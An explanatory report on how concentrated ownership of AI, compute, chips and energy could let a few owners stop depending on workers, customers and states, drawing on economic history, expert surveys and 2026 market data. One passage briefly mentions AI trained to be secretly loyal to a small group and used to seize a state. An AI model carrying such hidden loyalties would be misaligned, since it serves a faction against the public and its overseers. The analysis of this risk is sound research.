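# Concentrated ownership of AI and the risk that its owners no longer need the rest of society

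## What would it mean for the owners of AI to be independent of everyone else?

Ownership of AI is concentrated when a small number of people, firms or governments control the most capable AI systems and the chips, power and machines these run on. Owners of machines have so far always needed other people to work the machines, buy the output and defend the property. If AI and robots could take over all these roles, the owners might no longer need anyone else, and most people could lose their income, their bargaining power or both.

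The owners of AI would be independent of everyone else in a closed automated economy, where their firms supply and buy from one another without needing outsiders. Outsiders here are people who neither control the automated systems nor hold a significant share in them. Suppose a company owns data centres, the solar fields and gas plants that power them, and mines and factories where robots build more robots. It buys chips from a second, similarly automated company and sells metal to a third, which builds rockets. AI systems design the products, draft the contracts and guard the sites. A few thousand people own all three firms. Many residents of a nearby city of a million people used to work in the mines. They would like their jobs back and would like to buy what the factories make, but they have nothing to offer that the three companies want.

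No such economy exists. Today's owners depend on other people in at least six ways:

- As workers. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs about 1.5 million, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from a careers-research organisation. An employer has to pay that many people and, to some degree, persuade them that the project is acceptable.
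- As customers. A firm that sells subscriptions earns nothing from households with no money.
- As suppliers. AI developers buy chips, electricity and machinery from firms they do not control. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors, as Stead and Hobbs note in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*.
- As taxpayers. Taxes on other people's wages help to pay for the courts, roads and schools that owners use.
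- As soldiers and police. A property right is worth little if nobody will enforce it.
- As officials. Presidents need generals and senior civil servants who could turn against them, and chief executives need boards.

### Capital, compute and automation

The three companies own what economists call capital, which means machines, buildings, software and other assets that people use in production and that earn their owners an income. The labour share is the part of national income that people receive for their work. If a country earns 100 and 60 of that goes to workers, its labour share is 60 per cent and the owners of capital get the rest.

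The economist Wassily Leontief used a prosperous Iowa farm family to show why it matters who owns capital, in a 1982 essay quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016). Over half a century, machines cut the family's working hours, and its wage income hardly rose or even fell, but the family grew richer because it owned the machines. The example leaves out the people who stopped farming. Farming's share of American workers fell over the same period from 25–30 per cent to 2–3 per cent, so, as the blog points out, something like nine in ten farm workers left farming altogether.

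The most important capital in AI is compute, the processing capacity (mostly specialised chips in data centres) that developers use to train and run their models. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Its developer can keep it on private servers and sell access, or publish its trained parameters, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. A model whose parameters are published is called an open-weight model, and anyone with enough compute can run it without the developer's permission.

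Full automation means that machines can do every task production needs, including building and repairing machines. The last requirement is demanding, since a factory with no workers of its own still depends on human technicians if it calls them in whenever the line jams.

### Three degrees of economic disempowerment

Economic disempowerment means that most people lose the income, ownership and bargaining power that let them influence what an economy produces and for whom. Discussions of AI often fail to distinguish three degrees of this loss.

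The mildest outcome is lower income. Wages or labour's share of income falls, but people still work, firms still sell to them, and a government can make up the difference with taxes and benefits if it chooses to.

Leverage is the ability to win concessions by withholding something the other side needs, such as labour, custom, taxes or military service. A pensioner can live comfortably without any labour to withhold, but relies on the vote and on other people's leverage to keep the pension safe. If the owners of AI no longer needed everyone else, a whole population could end up in the pensioner's position, without anyone else's leverage to protect it. 80,000 Hours grants that most people might then live better than today's very richest, "if the powerful chose to allow it". The outcome would depend on that choice, because strikes would no longer hurt the powerful.

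Exclusion from trade is a more extreme form of independence. The owners want nothing that outsiders can supply, so outsiders cannot buy anything from them. Outsiders could still trade among themselves, and how well they lived would depend on what land and tools they had kept.

In practice, owners can reach one degree of independence without reaching another. A poorly paid dock worker may still be able to stop a port, and a fall in labour's share of income is not evidence that owners could manage without customers.

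### Economic power beside the other kinds

Stead and Hobbs (2026) define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist. They define extreme AI-driven power concentration as a scenario in which AI gives one actor or a small group enough power "to severely disempower a majority of people", they use it to do so, and the disempowerment becomes structurally entrenched, meaning that the new order reinforces itself and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The power may be of several kinds, which support one another.

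| Kind of disempowerment | How AI could bring it about | What it would do for an owner of AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economic | Machines displace wages; a few developers capture most of the value; one country outgrows the rest | Provides the wealth |
| Political | Coups, corporate capture of governing bodies, mass surveillance | Keeps taxes and regulation away |
| Military | Automated enforcement; a decisive advantage in AI weapons and intelligence | Protects the wealth without human soldiers |
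| Epistemic | Control over what people see and believe | Makes it harder for outsiders to notice and organise |

The closed automated economy fits this framework imperfectly. The second component requires that someone exercise power over the majority, and an owner who merely stops hiring has not clearly done that, even if the effect on the former workers is the same. Lost leverage is one of the framework's mechanisms of entrenchment, under the name "human redundancy". In the economic scenario it is present from the start, because the automation that enriches the owners also takes away the workers' means of objecting.

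### Neither a machine takeover nor a coup

Much writing about AI risk concerns systems that seize power for themselves. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes this from a group of humans using AI to disempower everyone else. Owners becoming independent of the rest of society is closer to the second case. It assumes that the AI systems obey their owners, since owners who could not trust their systems would hardly be independent.

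Economic independence also differs from a coup because it could leave every institution in place, with elections on schedule and courts enforcing contracts. An 80,000 Hours profile describes how a few people might seize a state by hacking military AI or training it to be secretly loyal to them. In the profile's fictional scenario, AI companies generate most US federal tax revenue by 2032, and by 2035 their executives could take over the government council that directs AI but have no need to. The profile treats power grabs and economic forces as separate routes that can reinforce each other, and reports that experts disagree about which matters more.

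The remedies depend on whether the owner is a firm, its founders, its shareholders or a government. Spreading shares widely would make many outsiders part-owners, but founders who kept the voting rights would still be in control. If the owner is a government, taxing the owner would mean the state taxing itself, and citizens would face a state that can fund itself without them.

### From Leontief's horses to 2026

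Leontief was comparing workers with horses by 1966, according to *Learning more from horse employment history*. He developed the argument in a chapter for the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints. He wrote that smaller rations of oats could delay a horse's replacement by a tractor, just as lower wages could delay a worker's, but tractors keep improving while rations can only shrink so far. Farmers could then dispose of their horses without political trouble, since "horses don't vote". Unemployment did not rise steadily as he expected, although inequality did grow, as Conversable Economist observes. The history of horses partly supports both Leontief and his critics. The number of American horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways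 spread, according to figures from Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*. In England, railways wiped out long-distance coaches but created more work carting goods to and from stations. The internal combustion engine could later replace horses at nearly everything, and by 1960 the US horse population was 85 per cent below its peak. So a long record of jobs surviving partial automation is weak evidence about what happens once a general substitute arrives.

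Peter Frase, an editor at the socialist magazine Jacobin, took automation as given and asked what kind of society would follow. His *Four Futures* (2011) crosses abundance or scarcity with equality or hierarchy. Under abundance and hierarchy he gets "rentism", in which the holders of patents and copyrights charge everyone else for things machines could make almost free. Frase asked why these holders would need customers at all, and suggested that each might lack some of the licences required to meet every need and so need revenue to pay the others. If they could earn that revenue entirely from one another, the result would be close to a closed automated economy. Under scarcity and hierarchy he gets "exterminism", in which the rich need nobody's labour and the poor are, in a line Szetela quotes from the later book, "merely a danger and an inconvenience". Frase offered these as simplified types,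 not forecasts. Writing from 2025 and 2026 applies the question to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* and *The Intelligence Curse*, both of 2025, ask what becomes of people whom firms and states no longer need, and Stead and Hobbs place that loss among other forms of concentrated power. In a profile that gives funding figures as of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk.

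### How experts rate the risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks, and participants rated only those in which they claimed expertise; 80 people rated "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, looking five years ahead.

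The specialists on the panel gave power centralisation a mean severity of 3.47 out of 5, fourth of the 24 risks and only 0.02 behind the three tied for first. On average, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 18.0 per cent if firms and governments carry on as they are (95 per cent confidence interval 12.1 to 24.8), and at 11 per cent if firms and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. When the whole panel, specialists or not, named their top three concerns, 23.5 per cent included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent.

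The 18 per cent estimate covers more than a closed automated economy. The item includes unfair distribution of benefits, so a respondent could have had fairly ordinary inequality in mind. The definition of catastrophe also covers outcomes of very different severity, including both a financial loss above $100 billion and worldwide authoritarian lock-in. Saeri and colleagues caution that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers. The specialists ranked concentrated power alongside weapons and cyberattacks, and that ranking is probably more informative than the percentages.

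### Five conditions

Wages could fall long before owners became independent of anyone. The full scenario, in which outsiders lose their income, their leverage and their place in trade, needs five things to hold together:

1. Full automation. If some necessary tasks still require people, those people keep a wage and something to withhold.
2. Secure inputs. The owners must have land, energy, minerals and chips, or be able to get them from other owners. Any outsider who controls a scarce input has leverage.
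3. Concentrated and excludable control. Few hold the systems, and they can stop others from using equally good ones. Open-weight models close to the frontier would undermine this, provided outsiders had the compute to run them.
4. The ability to keep wealth against the state. A government that can still tax, regulate or expropriate the owners can share out what they produce, unless they have captured it, outgrown it or are themselves the government.
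5. A choice not to share. Owners who met the other four conditions could still give part of their output away. Frase feared that handouts would invite ever larger demands, until the rich retreated behind walls or did something worse. 80,000 Hours raises the possibility, without finding it very persuasive, that rulers who were certain of keeping power would have less reason for brutality, and that some might want to do good. Both are guesses about people in a position that no one has yet held.

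## Who controls compute, models and energy, and whom do they still depend on?

An advanced AI model needs specialised chips, data centres to house them and as much electricity as a large town uses. Different companies dominate each supply, and owners who wanted to do without everyone else would have to secure all three and prevent others from getting equally good models. Google combines more of these capabilities than any other company. It designs chips and trains frontier models, and the research institute Epoch AI estimates that it owns more AI compute than anyone else. But other companies make its chips, and most of its electricity comes over grids it does not own.

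| Layer | Leading companies | Latest share | Whom they still need |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip design | Nvidia | 83% of AI chip sales by value, early 2026 | Chip and memory makers; a few very large customers |
| Chip making | TSMC | 75% of contract chip-making revenue, third quarter of 2026 | ASML; chip designers |
| Chip-making machines | ASML | All of the machines that print the finest patterns | Makers of lenses and lasers; TSMC and its rivals |
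| AI data centres | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | 71% of AI compute, end of 2025 | Chips, grid connections, tenants |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 61% of spending, third quarter of 2026 | Business customers |
| Frontier models | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI | 30–40% of AI compute in use, end of 2025 | Data-centre owners, investors, customers |
| Electricity | Utilities and grid operators | No worldwide leader | Fuel, turbines, permits |

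### Chips and the machines that make them

Nvidia's 83 per cent comes from Stead and Hobbs, who probably drew it from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of estimates based on company accounts, analysts and press reports. The database prices each chip at what its final user pays. Google has mostly used its own chips itself, so they count at what Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom. Nvidia's chips count at what its customers pay, and its gross margin in the latest quarter was 74.8 per cent, so a chip it sells for $100 costs it about $25. If the 83 per cent was calculated this way, it overstates how much of the world's computing power Nvidia supplies.

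A few customers provide most of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to late October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of that came from data centres. Hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest data centres, paid $60.1 billion, or 56 per cent of the data-centre total, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Two hyperscalers, Google and Amazon, also design chips and are working to depend less on Nvidia.

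Nvidia has to pay for parts far in advance. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion in the spring of 2026 to $390 billion in October, and it attributed the latest increase mainly to long-term contracts for memory. Epoch AI estimates that memory accounted for 63 per cent of spending on AI chip components by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon at the end of 2025, up from 52 per cent in early 2024. The processor accounted for only 13 or 14 per cent. But a component's cost is a poor guide to its supplier's leverage, because a chip is useless without its processor, however little the processor costs.

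TSMC makes most of those processors. Its share of the most advanced semiconductors, which Stead and Hobbs also put at around 90 per cent, depends on which chips count as "most advanced". Counterpoint Research measures the broader market for making chips to other firms' designs. TSMC had 75 per cent of that market's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 72 per cent a year before, while Samsung had 6 per cent and China's SMIC 5 per cent. TSMC was briefly behind on the newest generation, 2-nanometre chips. Intel and Samsung both brought out devices containing their own in early 2026, while TechInsights, in its *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), did not expect the first devices with TSMC's until the third quarter. Samsung has not yet turned this lead into many orders. Too few of its new chips work, and Counterpoint Research thinks it must fix that before it can win large customers.

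All three companies buy their most important machines from ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that chip makers need to print the finest patterns. Samsung's and Intel's progress therefore gives chip designers an alternative to TSMC, but they still depend on ASML. ASML depends in turn on specialised suppliers such as the German lens maker Zeiss. No AI developer makes its own advanced chips, and an AI owner who wanted a secure supply of chips would have to control or replace this whole chain.

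### Who owns the data centres and who rents them

Epoch AI finds that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. It counts compute in H100-equivalents, or multiples of the Nvidia chip most widely used for AI in 2023 and 2024. Stead and Hobbs attribute over two-thirds of the world's AI compute to just three of these companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

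That figure looks too high. Meta held about 2.25 million H100-equivalents and Oracle just over 1 million, according to an article on Epoch's data reposted at longform.social. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world total at more than 15 million in January 2026, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts it at around 20 million by May. Subtracting Meta and Oracle from the 71 per cent leaves the other three with about 49 per cent if the total is 15 million and 55 per cent if it is 20 million.

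The two-thirds figure may describe cloud computing, the business of renting out computers of every kind. CRN's *Global Cloud Market Share Q4 2025; Google Grows, AWS’ Lead Narrows* cites Synergy Research Group in giving Amazon, Microsoft and Google 68 per cent of spending on cloud infrastructure in the last quarter of 2025. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) had put them at 63 per cent one quarter earlier, so the 68 per cent may cover a narrower part of the market. By the third quarter of 2026 their combined share was 61 per cent, with Amazon at 26, Microsoft at 19 and Google at 16, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). AI services make up only about a third of that market, so none of these figures measures a share of AI compute.

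SpaceX and Anthropic entered Synergy's ranking of the ten largest cloud providers for the first time that quarter (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). Their shares are small, at 3 per cent for SpaceX and 2 per cent for Anthropic (ChannelNews, *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre*).

The companies that train the best models are mostly tenants. OpenAI and Anthropic do not own the vast majority of the compute they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist provider CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each leading developer was using in December 2025:

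| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Together they used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, between 30 and 41 per cent of the world's stock. The rest of the stock ran other companies' software, smaller models, and systems such as those that choose advertisements. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, belongs to SpaceX and was unusual in owning most of its compute. SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, whose models compete with its own.

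Renting compute from a competitor is risky because the competitor can raise prices or keep new chips for itself. Renting from several providers reduces this risk, as does the revenue a provider would lose by turning a customer away. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly been looking to invest in their own compute.

### Electricity

The world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts of power by January 2026, about twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's power use grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes.

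Grids have struggled to keep up with demand from data centres, and Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, reviews several cases. Ireland's regulator adopted a new policy for connecting data centres because their fast-growing demand was affecting the security of the electricity system. In parts of London where data centres compete for grid capacity, a power shortage has delayed new housing. Ohio introduced special tariffs to make data centres carry more of the financial risk of the infrastructure built for them. Georgia's utility planners linked the growth of data centres to new generation and to keeping coal and gas plants available. In each place, a utility or public authority could delay a data centre, charge it more or set conditions. Large operators also have leverage because they can threaten to build elsewhere.

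A developer that waits years for a grid connection has money tied up in chips that it cannot switch on and that are becoming outdated. Building a power plant beside the data centre avoids part of the wait. xAI did this at Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. In July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department permitted it to run 15 gas turbines with a combined capacity of 247 megawatts, about an eighth of the power that OpenAI was using worldwide at the end of that year.

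The turbines made xAI less dependent on the local grid but more dependent on others. They burn gas that other companies extract and deliver by pipeline. Few manufacturers make large turbines, and operators rely on them for spare parts and repairs. A county office issued the permit after residents had objected to the pollution. AI companies can spend money on politics to win easier rules, but they still need government approval. Solar panels and batteries would remove the need for fuel, though the owner would need much more land, and equipment from other factories.

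### Selling access to a model or keeping it

A developer can sell access to its model or use the model in businesses of its own. Compute is scarce, so serving customers leaves less of it for the developer's own projects. Suppose an hour of compute does work worth $10 to a hospital, but competition from similar models holds the price at $3. The developer can't earn the $10 itself, because it has no wards, patients or licence to treat anyone. It should sell the hour unless its own projects would earn more than $3 from it. The running cost doesn't affect the choice, because the developer pays it either way.

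Keeping the model pays better than selling access to it if the market price falls or if the developer acquires what it lacked. For example, a developer with laboratories and the necessary approvals might earn more by designing drugs than by selling its model to drug companies. Using the model for research on the next one may also be worth more than $3 an hour, particularly if a small lead over competitors wins most customers. Secrecy also has some value, because competitors can train their own models on the answers of any model they can buy access to.

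So an owner would stop selling to outsiders when its own projects were worth more to it than what they could pay. OpenAI has not moved in that direction. Epoch estimates that the company split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024.

Google and Meta already keep some of their AI for their own use. Both run large models that choose what people see, including advertisements, and Epoch thinks these systems are probably very profitable. But keeping these models to itself has not made Meta, which has no cloud business, any less dependent on ordinary consumers. Advertisers pay for the results because the people who see the advertisements have money to spend.

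Developers have also withheld models for safety reasons. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, saying it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited group, after rating the model's hacking ability in the highest category of the company's own risk scale. The version OpenAI later released to the public refuses advanced hacking requests. Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced at the end of September.

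These releases show that developers can keep most people from using a finished model, because the parameters never leave the company's servers, but stopping other companies from building an equally good model is much harder. Three companies restricted a new model within about six months of one another, which suggests that none of them was far ahead. All three kept selling. OpenAI told investors that its growth had sped up after the launch of Astra, according to a Reuters source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

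A developer could still give safety reasons for a restriction that also suited its business. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the motive was safety or profit, since the people best able to judge a model's dangers are those who already have access to it.

### Competition from cheaper models

Withholding a model gives its owner an advantage only until someone else has one as good. In October 2025, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, according to Epoch's capabilities index. The gap may have changed since then, but a lag of that size would give a company that kept a model to itself only a few months before anyone with enough compute could run something similar.

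A September survey of 200 companies by Enterprise Technology Research, reported by Bloomberg Opinion (2026), found that open-weight models handle more than a third of the tokens that companies process, up from 23 per cent a year earlier. (A token is a word or part of a word, and the usual unit for pricing AI.) The companies expected the share to reach 41 per cent within a year. The share would be smaller if measured by spending, because open-weight models cost less per token and companies may use them for bulk work while keeping an expensive model for the hardest tasks.

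Prices per token have fallen even as the compute needed to run AI has become more expensive. OpenAI has cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that more cuts were possible. Microsoft and Meta, both large customers of Anthropic, have reduced their internal use of its Claude models in favour of their own systems.

The lead in capability does not last long either. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in 2026 to produce the most capable models, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). Epoch considered Anthropic "almost certainly well behind OpenAI in compute" in 2025, so having more compute did not keep OpenAI in front.

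This is good evidence against a monopoly on models but much weaker evidence against one on compute, because someone has to run an open-weight model, and for most businesses that means renting capacity in a data centre. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer open-weight models on their clouds alongside OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so they can earn money whichever model a customer chooses. The Bloomberg Opinion columnist concludes that power is moving from the developers to these three companies. Marciniak makes the similar point that competing models may all rely on the same cloud or chip supplier.

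Falling prices could eventually increase concentration. If some developers run out of money, the richest companies could cheaply buy what is left of them. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, compares this danger to the busts of the railway age and wants regulators to act beforehand.

### Customers, investors and promises to spend

Anthropic went public on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. The offering consisted of 980 million shares at $83 each, about 24 million of them sold by existing shareholders (Anthropic, 2026). The banks managing the sale also exercised their full option to buy another 147 million shares, and the offering closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). At $83 each, the 1.127 billion shares come to about $93.5 billion. Press reports generally give $81 billion, the total before the option. Even that smaller sum was a record, above the $75 billion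 that SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

OpenAI has not listed its shares but may do so as early as 2027. Meanwhile, it is reportedly seeking private money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Anthropic's successful offering has added to the pressure on OpenAI to move quickly, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*.

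Some of Anthropic's new investors are also its suppliers. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AMD were among the companies that bought a further $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the public offering. Amazon already owned nearly 15 per cent of Anthropic and Google about 13 per cent, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 21% after $107.3 billion IPO breaks record*. In its filings, Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

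Its seven founders together hold about 10 per cent. Each is worth more than $20 billion on paper, and they have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares in the company. Small investors received 15 per cent of the shares on offer, or about 1 per cent of the whole company. A public listing therefore spreads ownership less than it might seem to, especially as most households own few shares of any kind. These percentages are for shareholdings, and voting power can be distributed differently.

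Anthropic is still unprofitable and needs investors because it has promised to spend far more than it earns. Its prospectus shows revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and $900.9 billion of committed infrastructure spending through 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). At the third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion, the commitments equal more than 13 years of revenue. After the offering, but before the banks used their option to buy more shares, Anthropic had about $230 billion in cash, roughly a quarter of its commitments.

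OpenAI and Anthropic are expected to spend far more over the next few years than they now earn. Bloomberg Opinion reports that their combined spending on data centres, chips and computing power is expected to reach $1.3 trillion by the end of 2030, or $325 billion a year if spread evenly over the four years from 2027. Anthropic's third-quarter sales were equivalent to about $67 billion a year. OpenAI told investors in October that its revenue was running at $50 billion a year and would reach $70 billion by the end of 2026. According to Epoch, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026 alone, roughly equal to a year's revenue at the October rate.

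The gap would close if revenue kept growing fast enough. Anthropic's grew by around 50 per cent in the third quarter, down from a quarterly rate of 140 per cent earlier in 2026. At the third-quarter rate, sales would still grow about fivefold in a year, but investors can change their minds faster than that. Prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October and at $1.1–1.3 trillion a month later, after the company had briefed them on its finances and technology shares had fallen sharply. Anthropic has indicated that it probably won't sell more shares for the foreseeable future. It expects to move closer to profit and, as a listed company, to borrow more easily, which would shift some of its dependence from shareholders to lenders.

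The whole industry has made a similar bet. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia University, estimates that spending on AI data centres in the United States will reach $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, according to Prospect. That is 3.63 per cent of national income a year, compared with 2.24 per cent for the American railways between 1870 and 1890. His total is higher than the companies' own figures, even though he assumes that developers will complete only about 55 per cent of the projects now planned or under way. He calculates that AI would have to bring in $3.5 trillion in 2032 for the investment to pay off. That is about 30 times what OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning in the autumn of 2026, although other companies sell AI too.

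Prospect argues that revenue on this scale is possible only if employers spend on AI what they now spend on wages. If so, the owners' plans depend on AI replacing a great deal of labour and on employers still having enough customers to pay for the AI.

### How far today's owners are from independence

Some trade in AI already looks like the start of a closed economy. If Nvidia invested $10 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spent it all on Nvidia's chips, the money would return to Nvidia, which would also have a stake in Anthropic to show its shareholders. Critics call this circular financing and worry that it inflates a bubble.

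Some of the money leaves the circle, however. At Nvidia's current margins, about $2.5 billion of the $10 billion goes to the companies that make the chips and their memory, and from there to their workers, suppliers and governments. Nvidia's stake is also worth something only if Anthropic eventually makes a profit from its customers, which at present are mostly businesses that buy AI to serve customers of their own.

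OpenAI and Anthropic still depend heavily on others. They rent their compute, rely on outside funding, and would have to abandon most of their plans if they lost their customers or investors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are in a stronger position. They own data centres and have profitable businesses outside AI, so they could survive a collapse in AI investment.

But those other businesses depend on the public, so the companies that need investors least are also among the most dependent on ordinary customers. Amazon took in almost $202 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and only $46 billion of that came from cloud computing. Most of the rest came from shoppers, the merchants who sell to them and the advertisers who want to reach them.

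## Can an economy run without most people as workers or customers?

A common objection to the idea that owners could do without the rest of society is that if machines take people's jobs, nobody will be able to afford what the machines make, and the owners will be ruined along with everyone else. Amazon, for example, would lose most of its revenue if its shoppers lost their wages. Martin Ford argues in *Why the Robot Revolution May Turn Out Worse than you Think* (2013) that every chain of purchases has to end with a person or a government that wants the product for its own sake. A business buys steel or robots only to make something else, and it stops buying when its own sales stop. A robot that replaces a car worker will not buy a car, and consumer spending accounts for around 70 per cent of American GDP.

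### Who would buy the output?

Producing something creates income for somebody. Suppose a fully automated economy makes $100 billion worth of finished goods in a year. It pays no wages, so (leaving taxes aside) the owners receive the whole $100 billion as profit. That is enough to buy everything the economy made.

The owners could consume, and because they are people, their purchases would count as final demand even by Ford's definition. But a few thousand people can only use so many houses and cars. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) gives the example of the comedian Jay Leno, who owns far more cars than he has time to drive. Suppose the owners spend $30 billion on themselves.

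They could also invest the other $70 billion in new mines, power plants and robot factories. National accounts treat a new machine as a final purchase, just as they treat a household's new sofa. Most firms today invest because they expect to sell to consumers later, and Ford would reply that this is the only reason firms invest. But an owner who wants a fleet of spacecraft in ten years has a reason to build a factory now, even if no household will ever buy anything from it.

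Ford is right that trade between firms doesn't add a third source of final demand. If a mine sells metal to a robot factory and the factory sells robots to the mine, both firms are buying inputs for further production. But this trade does explain how every firm in a closed automated economy could have paying customers without selling anything to the public.

Demand falls short only if the owners try to hoard money. If they consume $30 billion, invest $50 billion and hoard the remaining $20 billion, goods worth $20 billion go unsold and firms cut production. The Foundation for American Innovation thinks too much investment would be just as bad. If owners put all their income into more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse, as with China's empty new cities. The comparison is weaker for a mine and a robot factory whose owners want the robots themselves, because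 the flats in those cities were built for buyers who never arrived.

Ford's objection is much stronger before a closed economy exists. If wages fell sharply in the next few years, the businesses that buy AI would have less to spend on it, and AI's owners could lose the funds they needed to become independent.

### A two-product economy

Even with buyers, an automated economy works only if its machines can produce their own replacements and a surplus. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. This is now called the von Neumann growth rate.

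Take an economy with two products, machines and energy. Making one machine uses up 0.3 machines and 0.4 units of energy. Making one unit of energy uses up 0.2 machines and 0.1 units of energy. The economy starts with 100 of each and can make 200 of each:

| | Machines used up | Energy used up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Making 200 machines | 60 | 80 |
| Making 200 units of energy | 40 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

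Producing equal amounts of the two products uses up half that amount of each, so the economy doubles every period, from 100 to 200, 400 and then 800. No other mix of products can sustain faster growth. In matrix terms, the largest eigenvalue of the input table is 0.5, and the growth factor is its inverse, 2.

If the owners consume half of everything, they take 100 of the 200 machines and 100 of the 200 units of energy. What remains is exactly enough to make 200 of each again, so the economy can continue forever without growing. If the owners consume a quarter of the output, the economy grows by 50 per cent a period, and if they consume more than half, it shrinks.

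The result changes if production includes even one task that only people can do. Suppose making each machine and each unit of energy also takes an hour of a human technician's time, and the technicians can supply only 2,000 hours a period. Output rises to 200 of each product, then 400, then 800, and stops at 1,000. Making 1,000 of each uses up only 500 of each, so the owners have a surplus, but they can't use it to expand production. If the owners compete to hire technicians, the technicians could in principle bargain for all of that surplus.

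If new tools halve the time the technicians need for each unit, the cap rises and output can double once more. After that, growth again depends on how quickly the human task improves. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks weak links and argue that they will limit any growth explosion. In their preliminary figures for the United States, the productivity of capital at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. Automation has raised growth mainly by moving work from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines, and the tasks that stay with people limit how much the faster tasks can add to output.

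Only tasks essential to production have this effect. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that machines can already pour coffee, yet a barista in Washington earns $17.47 an hour because well-off customers like a person to do it. That preference may keep people in work, but it would not stop an owner from building more robots.

### Estimates for the American economy

*The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (2026), an online article, applies von Neumann's method to 398 sectors of the American economy. It uses government tables of what each industry buys from the others, and figures for how much equipment each industry owns and how fast that equipment wears out. The calculation assumes no consumption and no foreign trade, so each sector's output is split into materials for other sectors, replacements for worn-out equipment, and new equipment. The new equipment determines growth.

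A hypothetical average industry shows why the answer can be so high. Suppose it needs 75 cents' worth of factories and machines to produce a dollar of output a year, and in doing so uses up 50 cents of materials and wears out 5 cents of equipment. If the remaining 45 cents goes into new factories and machines, capacity grows by 45/75, or 60 per cent, a year. Today, wages and household consumption absorb most of that 45 cents.

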